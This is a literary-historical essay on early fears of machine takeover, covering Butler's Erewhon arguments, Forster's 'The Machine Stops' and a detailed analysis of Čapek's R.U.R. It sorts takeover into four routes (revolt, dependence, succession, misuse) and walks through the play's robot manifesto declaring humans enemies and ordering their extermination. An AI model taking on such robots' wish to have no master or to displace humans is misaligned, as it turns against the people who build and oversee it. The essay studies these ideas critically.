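# Early warnings that machines might take control, from Čapek's R.U.R. (1920) to Turing's talks of 1951

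## The idea of machines displacing humanity, and Samuel Butler's argument

Between 1920 and 1951, a handful of writers and scientists in Europe and the United States described futures in which machines rule human beings, replace them or kill them all. The best known are the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot"; the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines; and the English mathematician Alan Turing, who helped found computer science. The English writer Samuel Butler had already argued, in three pieces published between 1863 and 1872, that machines would evolve as animals do and become the dominant kind of being on earth. Turing cited one of these pieces, the novel *Erewhon*, in 1951.

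### A later term, and four routes

Modern readers tend to call such futures existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, according to *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) applied it to any risk that, if things went badly, would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and severely reduce its potential.

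Thinking machines built on earth would also be intelligent and of earthly origin, so if "life" in this wording is read broadly, a future in which they thrive and people vanish might not count as a disaster. Bostrom's next sentence in *Existential Risks* suggests a narrower reading, because it refers to danger to humankind as a whole. Here the term has that narrower sense of a risk that something wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its prospects.

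Nobody writing between 1863 and 1951 had the phrase "existential risk", but Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* traces naturalistic ideas of human extinction back to speculative artists and worried scientists of the later nineteenth century, long before anyone made a field of study out of them. Reading Butler, Čapek or Turing as writers on existential risk is therefore a later reader's choice. It lets the reader ask the same questions of all three, but it also makes a short satirical newspaper piece, a stage play and a radio talk look like forecasts.

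These writers described four ways that machines might displace humans. In a revolt, artificial servants turn on their makers and seize power by force, as the robots do in *R.U.R.* In dependence, people come to rely on machines, without any force, until they can no longer refuse them or live without them. A city that would starve in a fortnight if its pumps and trains stopped is dependent in this way. In succession, machines follow humanity as the dominant kind of being, whether or not anyone dies as a result. For example, a last generation of humans could have no children and peacefully leave the planet to its machines. In misuse, some people dominate others using machines that have no aims of their own. A ruler with an army of obedient machines, for instance, need not worry that his soldiers will refuse to fire.

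The routes overlap. Butler's, for example, begins with dependence on machines and ends with succession by them. "Takeover" is the broader term for any outcome in which machines come to decide what happens to human beings.

Writers' ideas about what machines might do depended a good deal on the machines of their time. When Butler wrote in 1863, the advanced machines were steam engines, locomotives, power looms, the telegraph and clockwork. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose calculating engine decades earlier but never built it. By 1920 factories had electric motors and moving assembly lines, armies had tanks and aeroplanes, and large offices had punched-card tabulators that could sort and add, but each machine could still do only the job its parts allowed. By 1951 Britain and the United States had a few working digital computers, each of which filled a room.

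A digital computer follows instructions held in its own store, working in separate steps on symbols such as the digits 0 and 1. An operator can change what it does by changing those instructions, without rebuilding the machine. With a suitable program, and enough storage and time, it can imitate any other calculating machine. Butler had only machines like looms and clocks to consider, and a loom cannot be adjusted to do the work of a clock. He therefore could not point to one machine and imagine it learning to think, and had to argue about machinery as a whole, over many generations of design.

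### The argument of 1863

Butler (1835–1902) spent five years in New Zealand as a young man. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about self-reproducing machines, relate that he read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in 1859. Part of the idea was older than Darwin's book. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had already marvelled at "machines making machines" in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). Butler put the two together. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press of Christchurch, appeared on 13 June 1863 over the name Cellarius. It is a few pages long and wobbles between sermon and joke, but the reasoning comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

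1. Machines vary and improve by descent. The line begins with the lever and has reached the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Watches come down from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and may one day drive clocks to extinction.
2. People do the selecting and the breeding. Where nature decides which animals survive, human use decides which machines do.
3. Machines improve far faster than animals and plants.
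4. People come to live by serving machines. Every day more of them tend machines, or give their whole working lives to improving them.
5. So machines will in the end hold supremacy, and man will be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler's claims about variation, selection and speed hold up fairly well, if one takes "descent" loosely. Engineers copy earlier designs with changes, and buyers keep some designs going and let others die out. Butler also looked for vestigial organs, useless parts that survive in a few machines and show what they descended from. His comparison of speeds is weaker than it looks, though. Machines had grown quickly in power, precision and intricacy by 1863, but it takes a further argument to connect those qualities to whatever made human beings dominant.

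Another objection is that machines do not have offspring. Butler partly concedes this in The Press. He jokes that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines", notes that machinery already helps to make machinery, and admits that machines will depend on people to reproduce until they grow reproductive organs of a kind that people can hardly imagine.

By the time of the novel, Butler had a better answer. As Taylor and Dorin explain, he stopped looking for a single machine that bears another like itself and looked at groups. Flowers need bees to carry their pollen, yet nobody concludes that flowers do not reproduce. In an ant colony, specialised members do the reproducing. Butler now thought a complicated machine was more like "a city or society" than like one animal, and he asked how many machines had been made without the help of other machines. On this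 view, the whole body of mines, foundries, lathes and workshops reproduces, and engineers help it do so as bees help flowers.

The comparison with bees and flowers shows that things reproduced with another's help still form lines of descent, and that whatever induces the helper to help will spread along them. But this does not make the helper powerless. Unlike a bee with a flower, an engineer can redesign a machine or decide that no more of its kind will be made. Butler's argument therefore depends on whether engineers and their customers, collectively, could still stop if they wanted to.

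Butler expected machines to gain control through human dependence on them, and he comes close to ruling out a revolt. Machines cannot "kill us and eat us as we do sheep", he writes, because they need people to feed them, mend them, deliver their young and work up their corpses into new machines. If every animal in Great Britain except man died at once and all foreign trade stopped, he argues, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines without humankind would be as badly off or worse. Because people and machines need each other, Butler predicts that machines will treat people well, as people on the whole treat their cattle, and that man will probably be better off as a domestic animal than he is in his "present wild state".

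Nobody loses a battle in this story, since nobody fights one. Each new machine is a convenience to whoever adopts it, and the supremacy arrives as the sum of the conveniences. A reader who wants to call the result an existential catastrophe has to lean entirely on the "loses its prospects" half of the definition, and has to decide as well whether Butler is being sincere about the happiness of cattle. (He adds that sheep have gained more from human meat-eating than they have lost by it, which suggests that he is not.)

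The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible at present, the objection proves that our servitude to machines has already begun. The argument is clever but bad. A person may refuse to smash the looms because he cannot do without cloth, or because he has weighed cloth against the danger and prefers cloth, and only the first reason looks like bondage. Butler's test would also make every farmer a slave to his wheat. A fairer test would be whether people could still give up a particular machine once it had turned out to harm them.

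### The country that broke its machines

In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler describes a country that acted on the argument. The narrator crosses a mountain range into an unknown land, where a magistrate has him searched and looks with hatred at the narrator's watch. Soon afterwards he visits a museum full of smashed machinery: a cylinder and piston, a broken flywheel, a carriage built to run on iron rails, a case of dead clocks and watches. He learns that the Erewhonians once had better machines than Victorian England. Then a professor wrote a book to prove that machines would replace the human race, and it persuaded the country. Butler gives the text of the professor's book in three chapters, as "The Book of the Machines".

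A civil war followed between machinists and anti-machinists, and it is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won, wrecked the more complicated machines, burned the engineers' workshops and treatises, and banned all further invention. They spared anything that had been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reached through a series of compromises.

The age limit makes more sense in light of the professor's argument. He grants that the existing machines are harmless in themselves, but he is alarmed by how fast they are turning into something else, and he asks whether it would not be "safer to nip the mischief in the bud" and stop their progress altogether. On that reasoning, a useful new engine is dangerous because of its descendants, while a plough whose design has not changed in three centuries is no threat. The Erewhonians are therefore acting on a trend, before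 any machine has harmed them.

In Butler's story, the anti-machinists oppose inventions but win their war with the help of several new ones, because the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insist that they use every known improvement in weaponry. The ban on machines that follows holds for centuries. But about two hundred years before the narrator's visit, when passions have cooled, scholars start to dig up fragments of the machines and write treatises on what each one was for. By the time he arrives, people have recovered most of the knowledge but have no wish to use it.

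In the novel Butler is also gloomier about the relation between people and machines than he had been in 1863, comparing people to the hosts of a parasite instead of to contented cattle. Machines, he writes, have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Taylor and Dorin describe the process as co-evolution driven by market economics, which fills a gap in his bee analogy. Any one manufacturer can refuse a better engine, but a rival who accepts it will undersell him and the line of engines will continue without him, so the trade as a whole can hardly refuse.

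### Machines as extra limbs

A second Erewhonian writer replies to the professor that machines are extra limbs of the human body, not a separate kind of being. Butler took this reply from his own article *Lucubratio Ebria*, published in The Press on 29 July 1865. The title means roughly "drunken night-thoughts", and the article opens with a glass of hot whisky and water.

Samuel Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria" traces machines back to the first ape that carried a stick. The stick helped the ape stand upright, and the ape later used it to beat its younger brothers and then as a lever. Butler argues that the ape's descendants became "vertebrate machinate mammals", the only animals that add limbs to their bodies by forethought. Bees, he says, have changed little over the centuries because they never learned to do this. Modern man keeps part of his memory in a pocket-book, uses an umbrella as an organ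 against the rain, and shares with five hundred others an enormous foot, the railway train. Butler therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat machines as "identities", regard them as animals and expect them to triumph over mankind. He attributes this mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper", but he had written the earlier piece himself.

If machines are human limbs, there is no separate species that could rule us. The limb theory also fits Butler's evidence rather better than the theory of rival species does, since a train goes where its passengers and owners want to go. But people would still depend on machines, because a body cannot easily give up its limbs. A man whose watch matters more to him than his whiskers is closer to needing it than a man who merely owns one. Even the writer who makes this reply in the novel fears that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that weak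 bodies survive as well as strong ones, until the human frame withers into a rudimentary organ.

Butler goes on to consider who owns these mechanical limbs. He says the deepest division in humankind is now between the rich and the poor, who differ in bodily organisation more than any two races do, because only a rich man can attach a steamship to himself. He would measure a millionaire by his horse-power, and he calls the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". In *Erewhon* the joke becomes a custom, and the narrator's host is considered a man of at least 500,000 horse-power. Butler draws no political conclusion and claims only that the thousand-horse man is more highly organised, not better. Still, this is the nearest he comes to discussing the misuse of machines, because if machines are limbs, the danger lies in how many of them one person can command.

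### Whether better machines acquire interests

Even if Butler is right so far, his description could fit machines that want nothing. Wheat has spread across the earth with human help, and people would starve without it, but nobody thinks that wheat governs them. To show that human dependence on machines will lead to machine supremacy, Butler needs the machines to have interests of their own. His assumption that they will gain these interests as they improve is the weakest part of his argument.

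Butler's own account of selection counts against the idea that machines will displace humanity. In nature, animals that look after themselves leave more young, so self-concern builds up over generations. Machines are selected by a different rule, which Butler in The Press calls "subservience to the use of man". Buyers reorder the pumps that suit them. That process doesn't favour machines with aims of their own. If anything, it favours docility, as breeding did in dogs, and dogs, unlike machines, had wants before people bred them. Butler does say that people are giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will be to them what intellect has been to us. He may have had in mind something like a steam engine's governor, a pair of spinning weights that closes the valve when the engine runs too fast. But the engineer still sets the speed, so a governor doesn't give the engine aims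 of its own.

The successors Butler describes in 1863 are strange rulers. They feel no ambition, avarice or jealousy, and they live in the calm of a spirit "that knows no wants". It is hard to see what orders such a being would give, so supremacy must mean something weaker, perhaps only that people arrange their lives around maintaining machines.

In Butler's *Erewhon*, the professor argues that machines could become conscious even though they have little consciousness now. An observer of the young earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have wrongly sworn that nothing conscious could ever come out of it. The professor notes that a mollusc has little consciousness too. Conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, he says, while machines have made great progress in only the last thousand. He suggests that machines could become almost anything if the world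 lasts another twenty million.

The professor's argument shows that the mindlessness of present machines does not guarantee that machines in the distant future will be mindless too. It does not show that conscious machines are likely, and the arithmetic about speed adds less than it appears to, because no one had observed even a little consciousness growing in machines. The professor does wonder whether the steam engine may already have "a kind of consciousness", since nobody can say where consciousness begins, and he calls a hen's eggshell as much a machine as an egg-cup. But the eggshell example can also be used against him, because if an eggshell is a machine, then living creatures are full of machinery that feels nothing.

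At about the same time, Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, gave a more concrete account of how machines might evolve. Taylor and Dorin describe his paper "Ye Machine", written for a Cambridge debating society around 1867 and unpublished until 1994. Marshall imagined a device with sensors, moving parts and a brain of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turned at the same moment, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. It could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall speculated that such a machine might make others like itself with small accidental differences. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest, and natural selection "would thus be in full operation".

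The survival of Marshall's machines does not depend on buyers, so something like self-interest could accumulate in them. Butler's steam engines met neither condition, since they did not copy themselves or look for coal. His premise is weak for machines that people choose and build, but considerably stronger for machines that copy themselves and find their own fuel.

Butler can still fall back on the parasite passage. A weed harms the farmer by spreading, though it has no purpose, and machines might spread in the same way because people are competitive and lazy. The doubtful premise therefore undermines his prediction that machines will become supreme, glorious and calm creatures, but not his claim that humans will come to depend on them.

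### How seriously Butler meant it

Butler disowned the theory within weeks of publishing *Erewhon*. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, he calls it "obviously absurd" and says that he first developed it "for mere fun". He explains that he then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition. His target was the theologian Joseph Butler (no relation), whose *Analogy of Religion* (1736) was a famous argument by analogy. According to the editors' note on the letter, Joseph Butler compared divine government in the Bible with the order of nature to show that God had made both. Samuel Butler did not reveal his target in the novel because it already contained enough heresy, and because an explanation would have spoiled both the plausibility and the amusement.

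Later that month Butler visited Darwin. In his letter of thanks, *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he wrote that he had "intended no villainy by the machines" and that the preface to the second edition would make this clear. In that preface he regrets that reviewers took the chapters as an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity.

Butler may have taken the idea more seriously than his phrase "without a particle of serious meaning" suggests. He was writing to a man he feared he had offended, and had every reason to make it sound harmless. He had also returned to the argument repeatedly. According to his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he enlarged the 1863 letter into "The Mechanical Creation" for a London paper, the *Reasoner*, then rewrote and enlarged it again for the novel.

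The dates also suggest that Butler was not a convinced prophet. "The Mechanical Creation" appeared on 1 July 1865, and his own rebuttal, which treated machines as extra limbs, came out in Christchurch four weeks later. In 1901, long after Darwin's death, Butler wrote that the view of machines as limbs had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), a theory he still believed to be "quite sound". He made no such claim for the idea that machines would supplant mankind. He probably enjoyed that argument and kept returning to it, but never expected machines to take over.

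### George Eliot and E. M. Forster

Butler built his argument as a joke, but the idea soon appeared in other writing. George Eliot's last work, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), contains a chapter called "Shadows of the Coming Race", a dialogue about machines that reproduce and evolve by natural selection while human beings lose first their employment and then their powers of mind and body. Eliot's machines replace humanity without feeling anything, so her argument does not need Butler's premise that machines will become conscious. Butler suspected her of having "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated, and Eliot's narrator says only that such notions seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

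E. M. Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler. In Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each in a private room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, medicine, music and conversation through tubes and wires. They exchange ideas all day, and their bodies have wasted away. The Machine repairs itself with a "mending apparatus", but this breaks down and nobody is left who can fix it. The people die because a machine they cannot live without stops working, not because a conscious machine or a rival species turns against them.

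## R.U.R.: how the robots come to exterminate humanity

Forster's characters die because a machine breaks down, whereas the artificial workers in Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921) do their jobs very well for years and then kill every human on earth except one. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes the workers on a remote island and ships them worldwide.

Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's 1923 English translation slightly abridges the play, according to Standard Ebooks, a publisher of free e-books. The quotations here come from David Wyllie's later translation, which is complete. Wyllie gets a few details wrong, and for those the Czech original, Čapek's *R.U.R.* (2004) in Project Gutenberg's online edition, is more reliable.

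### Workers with the fewest possible needs

The robots are living flesh, not metal. Harry Domin, the company's director, explains their origin to a visitor, twenty-one-year-old Helena Glory. In 1920 a scientist called Rossum came to the island to study sea creatures, and in 1932 he found a substance that behaved just like living tissue although its chemistry was different. Old Rossum was a fierce materialist who wanted to show that the world had no need of God, so he set out to build a man complete in every detail, down to the appendix, tonsils and navel. He spent ten years on it, and the result lived for three days.

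Old Rossum wanted to make a human being but had no use for one. His nephew, an engineer who wanted only a worker, thought this ridiculous and saw no point in making a man unless one could do it faster than nature. Young Rossum treated human anatomy like an over-complicated engine and removed whatever a weaver or a clerk does not use, such as happiness, playing the violin and the wish to go for a walk. Domin tells Helena that the best worker is the cheapest, meaning the one with the fewest needs, so young Rossum "threw out the man and put in the robot". He shut his uncle up in a laboratory, where the staff eventually found him dead.

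The factory now mixes the dough for a thousand robots at a time, spins nerves and veins in a mill, and assembles the robots on a line, like cars. A robot can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopaedia word for word but never has a new idea. It has no sense of taste, feels hardly any pain and wears out in twenty years at most. Robots cannot reproduce, and the company gives some of them a female shape only because customers expect maids and typists to be women.

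Domin thinks robots are safe because they want nothing. When Helena refuses to believe that his typist, Sulla, is artificial, he offers to have Sulla cut open, and Sulla does not object. Helena has come on behalf of the League of Humanity to free the robots. Domin cheerfully tells her to preach to them, because shiploads of missionaries and anarchists have already tried. The robots remember every word and do nothing about it. The failure of hundreds of people to stir them up is fairly good evidence that they are docile.

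Occasionally, however, a robot smashes whatever it is holding, or stands still and grinds its teeth, and is scrapped. The managers call this "robot cramp". Domin blames a production fault, while Helena thinks it is a sign of a soul. He assures her that Dr Gall, the head of physiology, is looking into it, but Gall corrects him and says he is now working on nerves for pain. His reason is industrial, since robots that feel nothing put their hands into the machinery.

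### What cheap labour does

Busman, the commercial director, says a robot costs $120, clothes included, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workers and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, food included. The company sends out fifteen thousand a day. Factories buy robots to cut their costs, and those that don't go bankrupt. The same pressure kept Butler's manufacturers from refusing a better engine.

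Alquist, the head of construction, remarks that every worker in the world will be out of a job. Domin agrees and thinks it will be worth it. Within ten years, he says, robots will produce so much that nothing will have a price, and people will do only what they love. He admits that some terrible things may happen first, but says nobody can avoid them.

The first act takes place ten years later, and Helena, now Domin's wife, lists the terrible things that have happened. Workers rose against the robots and smashed them. People then armed the robots against the risings, and the robots killed a great many people. (This follows Čapek's Czech. In Wyllie's translation the robots defend themselves, which puts less blame on the employers.) Next, governments turned robots into soldiers, and there were more and more wars. Helena's old nurse, Nana, finds a report in a week-old newspaper that robot troops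 have massacred more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on a commander's orders. Domin calls all this a transition.

Up to this point the robots seem to want nothing for themselves. They kill because employers and governments tell them to, so this is misuse and not yet revolt. The killing also removes the people with the best reason to stop the process. Čapek's machine-breakers lose because the robots can shoot, whereas those in *Erewhon* win their civil war.

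### A world without births

The same newspaper reports that, once again, nobody has registered a birth in the past week. The paper arrived on the last boat before the revolt cut the island off, so people have stopped having children before the robots start killing on their own initiative.

Helena asks Alquist and Dr Gall why women have stopped having children. Alquist says that nobody needs to work, suffer or do anything at all any more, that the world has turned into one long orgy, and that women will not bear children to men who have become superfluous. Dr Gall admits that he does not understand it. He says that perhaps it is because there is too much labour and no need for mankind, then adds that it is as if making robots were an offence against nature.

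Neither Alquist nor Gall describes a mechanism. Alquist's account could explain a fall in births, since people who live for pleasure may not want children, but it can hardly explain why no children are born anywhere, week after week, when some couples would still conceive by accident. Gall is a physiologist but offers no physiological explanation. The idea is probably the weakest step in the plot as a forecast, though it works on stage as an image because the room is full of beautiful forced flowers that turn out to be sterile too.

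Within the story, though, it is fatal, because if women have no more children, the last human being will die in about a century whatever the robots do. Later that morning Domin says he wants to keep humanity at the helm for just another hundred years, roughly as long as it could survive without children. (Wyllie misses the Czech idiom and translates it as mankind having "his nose to the grindstone".)

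Čapek therefore gives humanity two ways of dying out. People can decline quietly, depending on robots for everything until they are no use even to themselves, or they can be killed in the robots' revolt. Either would be enough on its own, but both require robots cheap and numerous enough to do the world's work.

### From Helena's request to the last man

Helena pities and fears the robots. She thinks that if they were a little more like people, they would understand people and could not hate them so much. Three years before the revolt, Dr Gall, who is in love with her, gives in to her pleas for robots with souls. He can alter only the physiology that might go with a soul, chiefly the robots' "level of irritability", and he does so secretly in no more than a few hundred of them.

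Radius is one of these. Gall has given him the biggest brain in the world, and Helena has put him in the library so he can show everyone that robots are as good as people. One morning he smashes some statues. He tells Helena that he will not work for her, that he wants no master, and that he wants to be the master of people. Gall checks his pupils, jabs his hand with a needle, sees him flinch, and concludes that the outburst was rage or defiance, not robot cramp. The company's rule is to scrap such robots. Helena writes a note asking Domin to spare Radius, and gives it to Radius to deliver.

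Then she asks Gall what would happen if the company suddenly stopped making robots. He says it would be an enormous blow, because people would have to go back to where they had been, unless it is already too late. After he leaves, she fetches old Rossum's manuscript, which contains the secret of making robots, and burns both copies in the fireplace, hoping that people will have children again.

She doesn't know that the men have spent the week waiting for a revolt to reach them. A robot union in Le Havre has issued a call to the robots of the world. The telegrams have stopped, and so have the ships, which used to come twenty a day. Now a mail boat is on its way, due at half past eleven and exactly on time, and the managers drink to it. Hallemeier, the head of robot psychology, says that if the timetable is in force, so are the laws of men, of God and of the universe. None of the managers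 considers that robots could also keep the boat on schedule.

The boat brings no post, only bundles of a printed manifesto in which the robots declare man their enemy. They describe themselves as more developed, more intelligent and stronger than man, and call him a parasite on them. They order all robots to exterminate mankind, men and women alike, to preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then to go back to work, because work must not stop. They still want to work because young Rossum had removed every other interest from his workers, and these robots have so far acquired only one more, the wish to have no master.

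Robots have already boarded the *Ultimus*, the gunboat on which the managers meant to escape. About a hundred thousand of them surround the house in silence, and at the end of the second act they storm it. They spare only Alquist, who has taken to laying bricks because it calms him. Radius explains, "He works with his hands like a robot."

Čapek leaves the death of everybody else offstage. During the siege Fabry, the technical director, objects that it is not so easy to wipe out all of mankind, and nobody gives him a proper answer. In the third act the robots report that they have sent ships and expeditions everywhere without finding one human being.

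The robots are looking for people because they need someone who can make more robots. Their own machines produce only lumps of bloody meat. They have lengthened the working day and run out of room for the goods they make. They say the goods are for the next generation, but there is no next generation. Alquist, a builder, cannot rediscover the formula. The robots' leader, Damon, demands that he experiment on a living robot, and Alquist picks Damon. Alquist starts to cut but cannot go on.

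At sunrise Alquist wakes in the laboratory and sees two of Gall's robots, Primus and a female robot called Helena, who is laughing at how she has combed Primus's hair. He threatens to dissect her and then him, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve and reads aloud from Genesis. Gall made them both two years before this scene and died in the siege, so the robots have ruled for less than two years.

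The couple may not be able to have children. Gall had said that the robot Helena would never be a mother, and another robot has just reminded Alquist that people did not give robots the ability to reproduce. Alquist takes the couple's love as a sign that life will go on. If he is right, beings who can love but are not human will succeed humanity; otherwise, the robots will also die out within twenty years.

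### Who is to blame

While they wait for the attack, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Domin regrets nothing. He wanted to end degrading labour and make the whole human race an aristocracy. Alquist answers that the Rossums never dreamed of this, that the shareholders dreamed only of dividends, and that mankind is about to die of those dividends. He then accuses science, technology, Domin, himself and everyone else in the room. In the Czech, he says they have killed mankind for their own grandeur, for somebody's profits and for progress; Wyllie's translation omits the profits. Gall first blames Europe for teaching robots to fight, then himself for changing them. Helena says he did it because she asked him to.

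Busman, who has been adding up the accounts throughout, asks Gall how many robots he altered. He works out that there are a million ordinary robots for every altered one, so the experiment has practically no significance. He blames the uprising on the number of robots and thinks it was bound to happen once they were stronger than people. In his view, the directors were only filling customers' orders, though they thought they controlled production.

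Busman's ratio implies several hundred million robots. That is possible if output rose substantially after the first scene, since fifteen thousand a day for ten years comes to only about 55 million. But it does not follow that a few hundred robots are unimportant, because they can matter a great deal if they lead the others. Radius commands the siege. Damon, the best robot Gall ever made, went to a firm in Le Havre, the city where the robots first organised, and later heads their government. Čapek never states that Damon began the revolt, but he seems to have placed him in Le Havre on purpose.

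The ordinary robots' docility may have helped the leaders recruit them. The missionaries and anarchists had asked robots to want something, which robots could not do. The manifesto is an order with detailed instructions, and robot soldiers had already killed 700,000 people when ordered to. This is a guess, since no character explains how millions of robots came to join the revolt.

Pain is another possible cause, though nobody mentions it during the siege. A robot in the third act says that pain and horror turned the robots from machines into something else. Gall had set out to give robots pain before he met Helena, because he wanted to prevent industrial accidents. A robot also tells Alquist that the robots had to become the masters because people gave them weapons. Damon tells Alquist to read the history books, and says he learned from them that to be like people one must kill and dominate.

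Most of these causes would not have sufficed alone. Domin's dream did little by itself, because the orders would have come in under any director. Helena's request mattered only because Gall carried it out. In a world with few robots and no robot armies, Gall's few hundred would have gone to the scrap heap one at a time. And a vast number of robots would have been no threat while not one of them wanted anything. The revolt seems to have required three things together: enormous numbers, weapons and training supplied by people, and a few robots with wills of their own. (If robot cramp really was the beginning of a will, as Helena thought, the third might have come without Gall, and Busman would be nearer the truth.)

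If Alquist is right about why births stopped, customers' demand and the company's readiness to profit from it would have been enough to stop them, without Gall, Helena or the generals. The end of births is the only cause anyone names that could have ended humanity by itself, and no one person is responsible for it. Busman compares each "miserable, greedy, dirty new order" to a pebble added to an avalanche.

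### What might have stopped it

The managers had prepared for a revolt. Six months earlier Domin had noticed signs of one and ordered the gunboat. He planned to sail away with old Rossum's manuscript and leave the factory idle. Nobody else could make robots, so he thought the robots would give in after a month.

That seems optimistic. A good robot lasts up to twenty years, so a month without new ones would hardly trouble them, and they could kill the men long before the threat took effect. They start to plead only in the third act, when they have realised that they will die out. In any case, Helena has already burned the manuscript, partly because nobody had told her what it was for. The men had hidden the revolt from her to avoid worrying her. Domin, who does not yet know that the manuscript is gone, tells her, "Matters like this are not for you." Gall and Hallemeier remember most of the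 recipe, but not how to make two rare ingredients on which the robots' life depends.

The electrified fence works briefly. Fabry runs 2,000 volts through the garden railings (Wyllie's translation mistakenly has 200), and the current kills five robots and drives the others back. But the robots have turned the guns of the *Ultimus* on the house, and the fence depends on a generator room that a few people are still defending. Fabry has a small lamp that will stay lit as long as they hold out. It goes out when the generator room falls, and the fence loses its power.

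Busman proposes giving the robots the manuscript in exchange for safe passage for the people on the island, just over thirty of them. It is the best proposal anyone makes, because it offers the robots something they will need. Domin sees that if they sell, whoever holds the secret will be master of the world and mankind will never be free of robots, but he, Fabry, Gall and Hallemeier agree to sell anyway. Busman is appalled, since he had never meant to hand over the whole manuscript. When it turns out that there is no manuscript, he runs out with half a billion in banknotes to buy off the robots, although Hallemeier had explained ten years earlier that robots have nothing to spend money on. He touches the fence, and the current kills him.

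Fabry and Gall find some comfort in Helena's burning of the formula. Without it the robots will be gone in twenty years, and even a few savages on an island could begin again. Trading it to the robots would have saved about thirty people but left the robots in possession of the earth for good. By this reasoning Helena accidentally made the better choice, but only if the robots overlooked somebody and the survivors could have children. As far as the robots' search parties can tell, they overlooked nobody.

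Domin's own remedy is to replace universal robots with national ones. Every country would have its own factory, making robots with their own colour, hair and language, and people would train them to hate the robots of every other factory until they died. He announces the plan when he believes the revolt is over, minutes before Fabry arrives with the manifesto. The plan has some logic, since the revolt did spread through an appeal to all the robots of the world, and Gall says during the siege that it was a mistake to make the robots' faces so alike.

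But even without the manifesto, the plan would have come late, because hundreds of millions of universal robots were already at work and many had years of life left. More factories would also mean more places where the secret could leak, unless Gall kept making the two rare ingredients himself. And Domin would be teaching hatred to robots that governments already used as soldiers, and those robots might still hate people as well as each other.

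The humans also miss two chances to destroy Radius. Helena saves him from the scrap heap with a note, and during the siege, when Fabry aims a revolver at him, she begs Fabry not to shoot and Fabry lowers the gun. Killing Radius might not have changed much by then, with Damon in Le Havre and the manifesto already in print.

Stopping the manufacture of robots while people could still do their own work was the only measure that could have prevented extinction by either route. None of the directors argues for it, though Alquist prays for it. Helena begs her husband to shut the factory but cannot tell him why. When she asks Gall whether anyone is calling for an end to production, he says that would be suicide, because the people would lynch anyone who did.

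## The word "robot", and what Čapek and his audiences took the play to mean

Karel Čapek credited the word "robot" to his older brother Josef, a painter. He told the story in the Czech newspaper *Lidové noviny* on 24 December 1933, after a professor had brought up the Oxford dictionary's account of the word. Zunt's *Who did actually invent the word "robot" and what does it mean?* prints the article in Norma Comrada's translation. The idea for the play came to Karel all at once, and he ran with it to Josef, who was at his easel with a brush in his mouth. Josef told him to write it and went on painting. Karel said he did not know what to call the artificial workers. He had thought of *Labori*, from the Latin for work, but found it bookish. "Then call them Robots," Josef muttered through the brush.

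Čapek wrote this thirteen years after the event and tells it as a comic story, but he had no obvious reason to credit someone else with his most famous word.

Josef's story "Opilec" ("The Drunkard"), which he included in a 1917 collection, does not use the word "robot", although some reference works trace the word back to it. An engineer in the story builds a mechanical double. Zunt, citing the Čapek brothers' society in Prague, says Josef called it an *automat*. Horáková (2006), in *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn* ("85 Years of Čapek's Robots and Their Transformations"), says he called it a *mechanismus*. Josef may have used both words.

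### Serfs, slaves and workers

Dictionaries usually derive "robot" from *robota*, a Czech word at least as old as the Middle Ages. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, finds that a Czech-German dictionary of the 1830s defined it as work in general, hard or unpleasant work, work done badly because it was forced, and serfdom itself. It could also mean the fixed number of days a year that a serf had to work for his lord. The Austrian Empire, which then ruled the Czech lands, abolished that system after the revolutions of 1848. The Oxford English Dictionary records "robot" as an English name for this labour service from 1839, eighty-one years before the play.

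Bolton doubts that Josef was thinking of *robota* in particular. The anecdote shows only that he replaced a Latin root with a Slavic one, and the Slavic languages have many words for work built on *rab-* or *rob-*, as well as an old word for a servant or slave. Bolton seems right about Josef, but Karel had the harsher meaning in mind that year. In May 1920, six months before the play came out, he reviewed a book in praise of creative labour and listed "subjugation, slavery, robota" as the means by which a ruler makes others work. He went on to call machines "slaves of iron" that have made human slaves unnecessary.

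A serf who had worked the days he owed his lord could work the rest for himself. Rossum's robots have no days of their own, so they would be worse off than serfs if they minded. The name "robot" fits Helena's view of them better than Domin's, because Domin thinks he is selling a machine that wants nothing, while a serf is a person who would rather be doing something else.

Bolton points out that the word first appeared in the play's English subtitle, *Rossum's Universal Robots*, so a Czech reader in 1920 would have met it as a foreign brand name containing a familiar root.

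### The first productions and the English version

The play was in print by November 1920. The National Theatre in Prague was to give the first performance but postponed it. Nobody told the Klicpera company, an amateur group in Hradec Králové, which performed the play on 2 January 1921 under the direction of a state railway inspector. The National Theatre followed on 25 January. Josef Čapek designed its costumes and dressed the robot labourers in blue overalls much like a factory worker's. According to Horáková, only the actors' stiff faces and jerky movements showed that the robots were not human.

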